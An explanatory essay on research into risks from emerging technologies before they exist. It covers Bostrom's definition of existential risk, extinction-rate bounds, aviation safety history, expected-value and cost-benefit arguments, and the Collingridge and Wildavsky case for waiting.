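# Early research on risks from emerging technologies

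## Why new technologies bring risks without precedent

Early research on risks from emerging technologies is the study of a technology's dangers, and of remedies for them, before the technology can cause the harm. An emerging technology does not yet exist in mature form, so people must judge its effects in advance. Past examples include nuclear weapons in 1939 and genetic engineering in the early 1970s. Current examples include advanced artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Most new technologies cause problems that people can fix as they arise, but a few might cause harm so widespread and permanent that nobody could fix it afterwards. Researchers who agree that such cases exist still disagree about how much useful work anyone can do on them in advance, partly because of what makes these risks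 unusual.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the common definition of an existential risk, which is one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at it by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly each member would suffer. A risk is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them.

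| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A world war fought with conventional weapons belongs in the same cell as depletion of the ozone layer, because humanity could eventually recover from it. This classification does not imply that such a war would be acceptable or indicate how likely it is, since probability is a separate dimension for every cell.

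Extinction is a fairly clear idea, but "potential" in the definition depends on what one hopes for. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, report the complaint that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes much to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their present biological limits, and that most people alive may not share it. James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, objects that the firm line between terminal and endurable encourages readers to picture a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and to neglect the process that leads up to it. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out, a nuclear war that humanity survived could leave it without the resources to divert an asteroid, so an endurable disaster can lead to a terminal one.

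Humanity's long survival limits how large natural existential risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this limit from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so that rate is a likely upper bound. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely upper bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

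The bounds are open to survivorship bias, because only survivors can calculate them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways and found that it distorts the bounds badly only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they consider implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a different doubt, raised by the researcher Seth Baum, that early humans' survival record may make modern civilisation look safer than it is, because early humans did not depend on power grids and long supply chains.

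Humanity has no comparably long record of surviving the risks that people create. By the same one-in-ten standard, surviving the 81 years since the first atomic bomb is evidence against only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so the method can't set an upper limit on its risk.

Objective risk is the actual chance of harm, whether or not anyone knows it, while subjective risk is people's best estimate of that chance from the evidence they have. Bostrom argues that decisions have to rest on subjective risk. He therefore counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some of the bomb's builders feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know it could not.

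Asteroid 2024 YR4 illustrates the difference. Over two months in the winter of 2024–25, the European Space Agency's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose as high as 2.8%. By 25 February 2025 the estimate had dropped to 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). The asteroid had not changed course. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) explains that each night of observation narrowed the region where the asteroid could be in 2032, and the percentage rose for a while because Earth was still inside that shrinking region. A disciplined subjective estimate can therefore change by a factor of thousands, even when, as in this case, researchers have an object to observe.

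### How societies usually learn to manage danger

People learn to deal with most dangers by trial and error. Something fails, somebody finds out why, and a new rule or design removes the cause. Aviation is probably the best-documented case. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells the story of an airliner that shows both how this process works and how badly it can go wrong along the way.

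The Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Investigators blamed the storm, which is still the official cause. On 10 January 1954, another broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland modified every part its engineers could imagine being the cause. Their list of possible causes included fatigue (the slow growth of cracks under repeated load) in the wings but not in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

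Investigators then submerged a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of successive flights. After 1,830 simulated flights, on top of 1,230 real ones, the metal split at the corner of a squarish window. Salvage teams then knew what to look for, and they soon recovered a piece of the Elba wreck with the same kind of crack.

De Havilland tested a prototype Comet fuselage to twice the normal working pressure, well beyond what the rules required, and later put the same fuselage through 16,000 pressure cycles before it failed. The aircraft's planned life was 10,000 flights. But the overpressure test had altered the metal at the window corners and made that fuselage unusually resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had a fatigue life of about 1,000 flights. The company had studied the danger in advance and still overestimated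 the fatigue life by a factor of about sixteen. In July 1956 the British rules changed to require that fatigue tests use a cabin that had not been through an earlier strength test.

The FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) describes how the cycle then repeated. In 1956 American rules began to allow "fail-safe" designs, with enough redundancy that one broken part would not bring down the aircraft. Some engineers doubted early on that this was enough. In 1977 a Boeing 707 operated by Dan-Air lost part of its tail to a fatigue crack, and in October 1978 the regulator adopted rules that relied on inspections to find cracks before they became dangerous. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a section of its fuselage in flight. The Aging Airplane Safety Act followed in 1991, then a requirement for full-scale fatigue tests in 1998 and, in 2011, limits on how long an airframe may stay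 in service.

Commercial flying has become far safer. Boeing's data, which Linda Werfelman cites in *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (2025), show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.09 per million flights for 2025, excluding the Boeing 787 crash that June, whose cause was still under investigation. Including that crash, the rate is about 0.11, roughly one three-hundredth of the 1959 rate, though the two manufacturers differ somewhat in what they count. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses a broader count and also reports recent improvement, with one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier.

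Accident investigation is only part of the reason flying has become safer. Airbus also credits training, regulation and each new generation of aircraft. For instance, the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% with the introduction of better cockpit displays and terrain warnings. Airbus sells the newest generation, so it has an interest in that account. Still, terrain warnings were a response to a kind of accident that had already happened many times.

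Steam boilers followed the same path more slowly. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. Public outcry followed an explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905. The society published its first national boiler code in 1914, over the protests of some manufacturers. The country went decades without a national code, but it could withstand the delay.

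### What the cycle needs

These histories share conditions that are easy to overlook because they almost always hold in ordinary life. Society as a whole could survive the failures, even if the victims could not. The failures also recurred. Repairs after the crash near Elba missed the fault, and a similar crash near Naples prompted the tests that found it. Investigators could recover evidence of the causes, even from the seabed. There was time to ground the fleet between crashes. Regulators and professional bodies outlasted the accidents and wrote the lessons into rules that bind even engineers who have never heard of the Comet.

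An existential catastrophe by definition rules out survivability and repetition. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the case. If humanity died out, no investigators or institutions would remain to keep the lesson. If it survived in a permanently reduced state, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to undo it. The time to respond varies most. An asteroid can give decades of warning, while a self-replicating organism that escaped into the environment might give very little. Bostrom therefore concludes that a reactive approach is unworkable for these risks.

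Burton argues that existential risk prevents people both from learning to solve a particular problem and from what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called "learning to learn", which means forming habits by solving many problems of the same class. That seems too strong. Habits such as building in redundancy, or testing the version that people will actually use, came from work on aircraft and boilers and ought to carry over to other machines. But nobody can learn from experience whether those habits are enough when the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

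Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a species-destroying one. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such smaller-scale precedent.

### Three kinds of missing experience

"No experience" can mean at least three things. There may be no data on how often the event happens, no tools that anyone has tried against it, or no institution whose job it is to respond. For asteroids, we have the data, a tested tool and a responsible institution. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and on that basis put the chance of one striking in the coming century at roughly 1 in 120,000, a figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take from the philosopher Toby Ord. In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck the asteroid Dimorphos in a successful test of deflection by impact, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid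 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. When the odds for 2024 YR4 climbed in January 2025, an International Asteroid Warning Network was already in place to send out a memo, CBS News reported.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists considered whether its collisions might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without catastrophe, which gave the physicists a substitute for frequency data. Even so, the estimates of the risk that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins collect range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. In 2002 Bostrom observed that advance review of hazardous experiments was ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead.

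The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the use of engineered diseases as weapons for decades, and medicine has long experience with natural infections, but there are no data on how often engineered diseases cause disasters. Ord puts the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, while Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call it extremely unlikely, though they do not rule it out. Both are expert judgements, and no count of past events can settle which is right.

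People can design and test tools and found institutions before a disaster, but they cannot collect statistics on an event that has never happened. Early research on such an event must therefore rely on theory, analogy and small-scale experiment.

### Public goods and expected value

Even a government that takes such a risk seriously has a reason to leave prevention to others. Protection from an existential risk is a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, of which 4% goes to one country. That country would spend $10 billion to gain $4 billion, so it waits, as does every other country in the same position, although together they would gain far more than they spent. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, made this point to explain why nations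 underinvest in preventing disasters. It added that small yearly probabilities accumulate, so that a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to nearly 10% over a century.

Expected value is the usual way to compare a small chance of a huge benefit with a certain but modest one. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A programme that is sure to save 10,000 lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives. One with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the death of all eight billion people has an expected value of 80,000 lives, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Counting future generations raises the second figure enormously, and critics object that such calculations draw attention away from people who are suffering now. The ranking also depends on the probability used. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the second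 programme's expected value is only 800 lives, less than the first's, and without frequency data it is very hard to tell those two probabilities apart.

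## The case for research before the technology exists

If people cannot safely learn from the first failure, they have to work on prevention before it happens. Bostrom drew that inference in 2002 and called for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to bear the moral and economic costs of preventing them. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) also explained why such work is hard to do well. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014), a policy brief by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, estimated the danger in monetary terms. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) made the case to the British government in a volume of evidence for its chief scientific adviser. Beckstead, Ord and Bostrom all co-wrote the brief, so the agreement between these texts is not independent confirmation.

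The argument that these texts share runs roughly as follows.

1. An existential catastrophe would be so great a loss that even a very small chance of one has an unacceptably large expected cost.
2. People cannot learn to prevent such a catastrophe by trial and error.
3. The technologies that could cause one may develop faster than politics can respond.
4. Once these technologies have spread they will be hard to control, probably harder than nuclear weapons.
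5. Markets and governments, following their usual incentives, will supply too little protection.

Conclusion: governments and researchers should investigate these dangers and prepare responses now, even while the threats and the remedies are speculative.

Research on the technology's risks is worth doing because the stakes are large. The reasons to do it early are that trial and error fails and that the technology is likely to advance and spread quickly. Ordinary incentives to do this research are weak, which suggests that it won't happen unless somebody sets out to do it.

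### Natural risks and new ones

Beckstead and Ord first set natural risks aside, using a simpler form of the survival calculation that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later made. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000, or about 2.7%.

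Beckstead and Ord write that both results are below 2%, but the one for *Homo erectus* is slightly above it. They may have meant to add our own 2,000 centuries to the 18,000, which would bring the figure down to 1.8%. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the natural risk of extinction is very probably below 1 in 500 per century and, for anyone who accepts the longer record as relevant, probably below about 1 in 5,000. The median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years, which is consistent with these estimates.

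The calculation doesn't work for new technologies, which have no such record. The record for nuclear weapons is short and not reassuring. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Suppose, for illustration, that one such crisis happened every century and Kennedy's lower figure was right. The chance of getting through ten centuries without a nuclear war would be (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Kennedy's odds were his impression of a single crisis, and they were odds of war, which humanity might well survive. They don't show that technology is likely to destroy us, but they give no grounds for confidence that it won't.

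Bostrom argues that a careful safety analysis can supply confidence where history can't, but only up to a point, because the analysis might contain a mistake. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment ends in disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning has a hidden flaw. Suppose also that, if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. As judged beforehand, the possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated figure.

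These numbers are invented, and a critic could fairly reply that by this reasoning nobody can ever show that anything is safe. But the reasoning also suggests that research can help in advance by checking for hidden flaws. In the example, an independent review that halves the chance of such a flaw nearly halves the total risk.

### What a catastrophe would cost

The Future of Humanity Institute tried to estimate the cost of the danger by counting only lost economic output, not lives. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year's output count for about 3% less than the year before, all future output is worth $70 trillion divided by 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion. The institute rounded this down to $2,000 trillion. It put the chance of a technological catastrophe at 10% over the century, or 0.1% a year, and assumed that a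 catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total, or $200 trillion. The expected loss is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

Every input is open to dispute. The 10% comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who presumably came because they took such risks seriously. The results below start from the unrounded $2,333 trillion and show the effect of changing the inputs.

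| Change to the inputs | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| Risk of 1% per century instead of 10% | $23 billion |
| One hundredth of the value lost instead of one tenth | $23 billion |
| All of the value lost | $2.3 trillion |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 3% | $100 billion |
| Discount rate of 1% | $700 billion |
| Economic growth of 2% a year instead of none | $700 billion |
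| 1% risk, one hundredth lost and a 7% discount rate together | $1 billion |

So the answer can be anything from $1 billion to a few trillion dollars, depending on choices on which reasonable people disagree. If growth matched the discount rate, the sum would be infinite.

The $200 billion figure, if correct, is what the world would gain each year by removing the whole risk, not a budget. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $2 billion a year, but the calculation doesn't help find such a programme. It does show that, on ordinary economic assumptions, a modest chance of a partial collapse is expensive even without counting the deaths.

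### Future generations and very small probabilities

Bostrom thinks the main loss from extinction would be the people who would never live. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the second would also destroy humanity's future. Most people think it is between peace and the first war. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 people could live on it. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. If humans settle space and minds can run on computers, Bostrom estimates that 10^52 lives are possible.

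One can care about extinction without counting lives in this way. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Others disagree, including James Lenman, who has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided that it doesn't happen too soon.

Almost anything multiplied by a number like 10^52 is enormous, so a chance of success far too small for anyone to estimate would outweigh saving the life of every person now alive. A government that reasoned this way could justify nearly any sacrifice by its citizens. Many people conclude that tiny probabilities of vast losses should not determine our decisions, whatever the expected value. Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

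Defenders of early research can reply that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. According to Bostrom, estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have studied it. This helps less than it might seem to, because a particular research project may make very little difference to a large risk. The risk could be 10% and the project's contribution still one in a billion, in which case the objection fully applies to the project.

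### Why a high risk can weaken the case

People who argue for preventing extinction usually claim both that the risk is high and that the future is immensely valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts expected-value reasoning but argues that if the risk stays high, humanity probably has no long future to save.

David Thorstad takes the basic model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the chance of extinction in each century is always r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

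Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which does not depend on the level of risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. But an effort that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2% per century, and only a two-hundredth of a century when the risk is 20%.

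*High risk, low reward*, the paper's later version, keeps the ways of escaping this result that Thorstad had already tried and adds faster kinds of growth. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries, which is more than before but still far from astronomical. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century. The value does become huge again if humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk.

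| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first will probably live a long life if they survive the weekend, so they should put great effort into surviving. The second faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

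Thorstad doubts that humanity is in the first position, because if powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but it probably wouldn't soon protect them against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more interesting argument, using an economic model in which people grow richer, gain less from further consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most people who are worried blame technology, and that it assumes societies divide their resources optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because some people who expect risk to fall rely on that possibility.

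The case for early research doesn't depend on a time of perils. Suppose research permanently removes a danger that would have added five percentage points to this century's risk, while other technologies keep the risk at 20% in every later century. On Thorstad's own model, that research is worth as much as 25 years of life for all of humanity, which is still a very large benefit, though it no longer outweighs everything else. Thorstad also grants that these models give little reason to doubt efforts that are justified by their benefits to people alive today.

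### The case for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to show that many efforts pass that test. They leave out future generations and use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. This avoids Thorstad's objection and the worry about tiny probabilities of astronomical losses.

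Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of under nine billion. This puts an average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

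Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Under the assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

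The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. At 0.01 points, its costs exceed its benefits even with their preferred value for a life and a 3% discount rate. A cut of 0.1 points would also be much harder to believe if the real risk were a tenth of Ord's estimates, because the package would then have to remove more than half of the decade's risk rather than about a twentieth.

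The case for the pandemic measures is better supported because it does not depend on forecasting an event that has never happened. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

This argument supports research on technologies that don't exist yet most strongly when their dangers might arrive within a decade or two. Research is cheap enough that even a small chance of success can justify it. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and on their cautious assumptions that sum breaks even if it has about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe within the decade. But the case is much weaker for distant dangers. If the catastrophe lay fifty years away instead of ten, discounting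 at 7% would shrink the $1.27 trillion benefit to about $43 billion, and many of today's citizens would die of other causes first.

For more distant risks, Shulman and Thornley would have governments act on concern for future generations only as far as citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They have in mind refuges for the survivors of a catastrophe, but the same sum would fund a lot of research.

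### Speed and spread

The atomic bomb is the main evidence that technology can advance faster than politics can respond. The Future of Humanity Institute points out that the United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. The first bombs were about a thousand times more powerful than earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more powerful again. By comparison, American engineers took more than thirty years to agree on a national code for boilers, which they already knew how to build. A government that waits until a weapon is nearly ready may not have time to set up an effective response.

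One wartime crash programme doesn't prove that other technologies will develop as fast. Beckstead and Ord acknowledge that predictions about AI have a mixed record. The premise requires only a real possibility of fast development, which seems hard to deny. But development could also be slow, in which case early researchers may spend years on a danger that turns out to be quite different from what they expected.

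Engineered viruses are also harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare and which governments can monitor. Engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment by comparison, and the knowledge can't be taken back once many people have it. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made mousepox deadly enough to kill half or more of the mice that should have been immune. Bostrom notes that they soon published the work in the open literature. Two years later a team led by Mark Buller found a way to raise the fatality rate to 100%, though it also found therapies that protected mice.

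People can lose control of a technology when it spreads, but also when stopping it is dangerous. In a case study that accompanies Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe cooling the planet with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. A single country might be able to start this. Stopping could be worse than never having begun, because the warming that the particles had held back might arrive all at once. Researchers would want to understand the effects of stopping before anybody starts.

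### Why protection may not arrive by itself

Protection from these risks is a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. The Future of Humanity Institute also argues that countries sharing the cost have to agree on how serious a risk is before they can act, which is far harder when nobody has seen the event happen. In an ordinary market, a few speculators who foresee an unprecedented event can bet on it, and prices will reflect their judgement even if everyone else ignores it.

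Politics within each country has the same effect. Regulation imposes visible costs on a few companies and agencies, while its benefits are spread across everyone and go unnoticed when it works, so most of the lobbying is against it. Future generations cannot vote. Bostrom observes that even a world government, which could not leave other countries to pay, would capture only the benefits to people alive at the time.

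If Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost to the United States alone, free-riding between countries can't explain why the United States doesn't buy it. They blame psychology and individual incentives instead. People find it hard to grasp a disaster on this scale, and hardly anyone gains personally from working for a safer world, although many would benefit from one. They estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. This premise is the one most likely to go out of date, and the case for extra effort in any field weakens as money and people arrive.

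### What the argument supports

If all five premises are true, it follows, as Beckstead and Ord conclude, that governments should investigate possible existential risks and develop responses even when the threat is highly uncertain. Justifying a particular restriction would also require showing that the danger is real enough, that the restriction would reduce it, and that this reduction would outweigh the forgone benefits and side effects, none of which the premises establish. Bostrom gives the example of an unlit cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Not knowing whether the lion is there is a good reason to find out before going in, but it isn't enough to decide whether to seal the entrance.

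In 2002, Bostrom also proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argued that, as a last resort, a state might have to use force against another that was developing a catastrophic technology without adequate controls. These proposals rest on extra assumptions about particular technologies, so a reader can reject them and still accept the case for research. Bostrom did not favour stopping technology in general. If humanity permanently failed to develop, that would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He thought that strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as rules about who must prove safety, easily become simplistic.

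By 2013 Bostrom was also warning that precaution can go wrong. Governments would have to get their precautions sufficiently right the first time, and few institutions can reliably do that. Leaders could use speculative threats as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk on net. Research money can also be misspent on minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study.

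Research itself can be harmful. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of asteroid deflection. Ord and others have thought it unwise to develop this technology because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that research done before a technology exists can discover something useful about it. High stakes and little time to act are reasons to want such knowledge, but they don't make it available. The Future of Humanity Institute conceded in its brief that many of these risks were still too unknown, and some too far off, for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome.

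## The case for waiting until more is known

People who favor waiting either doubt that much can be learned about a technology before it exists or think that later researchers will be better able to do the work. They don't necessarily think the danger is small. Research on a danger nobody yet understands takes people and money away from other problems, and researchers may have to start again once the technology takes shape.

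There are four main arguments for waiting: that nobody can foresee what a young technology will do, that societies protect themselves better by recovering from mistakes than by predicting them, that richer societies buy more safety, and that better research tools will become available. A person can accept any of these arguments without the others.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known version of the argument from ignorance in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

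One of his own examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission decided that the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance, and tarring the roads solved it. But nobody in the commissioners' position could have predicted smog, congestion and sprawling suburbs with enough confidence to justify controls. By the time those effects became obvious, millions of people lived too far from work to get there without a car.

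Collingridge used the example of lead in petrol to show how a technology becomes harder to control over time. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed the additive, and refiners built their plants to match, so removing the lead meant changing engines, refineries and fuel standards together. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

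*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people turn them into products, use them widely and reorganise their lives around them. Research on the dangers of an early design may therefore concern something that nobody will ever build. Toby Ord calls our poor view of distant dangers nearsightedness. For similar reasons, a panel of AI researchers in 2009 was sceptical of the more extreme predictions about their field, and some scientists today call the alarm about mirror bacteria premature.

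Collingridge concluded that people should make decisions they can reverse, rather than try harder to forecast. They should choose options whose faults will show up quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. He named several things that make a mature technology inflexible. Other industries come to depend on it, as carmakers did on leaded petrol. Competitors can't give it up unless their rivals do too. Long lead times delay learning, so if a power station takes ten years to build, its operators can't discover its operating faults for ten years. When a technology is large in scale, people can run only a few trials, and each is expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect his work with incrementalism, the view that policy should advance in small steps that people can correct.

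Collingridge's dilemma is an odd basis for waiting, because half of it is that a technology becomes harder to control once it is widespread. His remedy also requires early work. Before a technology spreads, somebody has to find out which decisions about it would be hard to undo, and that can be much easier than predicting how people will use it. A biologist doesn't need to know what products a self-replicating organism might be good for to ask whether anyone could recall it after it escaped. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case of an error that nobody can correct, so a follower of Collingridge has more reason to worry about it than about a reversible harm such as smog.

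People also sometimes know more about a technology's risks early on than the story of the car suggests. At a conference that the US Surgeon General held in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that leaded exhaust would slowly poison the public. They were right, but sales continued for decades. This counts against the claim that nobody can foresee harm, though it also shows that an early warning may not prevent it.

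The part of Collingridge's argument that still holds is the warning against detailed work that depends on one guess about a technology's final form. Much of what early researchers might want to do is work of this kind.

### Recovering instead of predicting

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that people overrate prediction even when it is possible. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies. Anticipation tries to prevent harm before it happens, while resilience means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". He objected to it partly because he thought no central mind knows enough.

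His reasons are mostly practical. Experts can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur. If they list a thousand dangers and five turn out to be real, a budget spread evenly over the list spends 0.5% of the money on real ones, and the actual disaster may not be on the list. Wealth, medical knowledge and good communications help against almost any danger, including those nobody thought of.

Precautions can also do harm. Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one that is much less well understood.

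On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wildavsky had recently published an article arguing that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", and four days after the accident he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend it. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the breakdown refuted him, because accidents show that risk is part of life. The outcome supported this view fairly well. The accident released little radiation, and operators and regulators used what they learned from it to improve training and control rooms. But they could learn from it because most of the radioactive material stayed inside a containment building, which engineers had included in anticipation of an accident.

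Wildavsky based the choice of strategy on how well people can predict a danger and whether they know what to do about it. He recommended anticipation when they can predict the danger well and know how to respond, as with a vaccine against a familiar disease. He recommended resilience when neither is true, and mainly resilience in mixed cases. Most existential risks from emerging technologies would seem to call for resilience, since the dangers are hard to predict and the remedies are uncertain.

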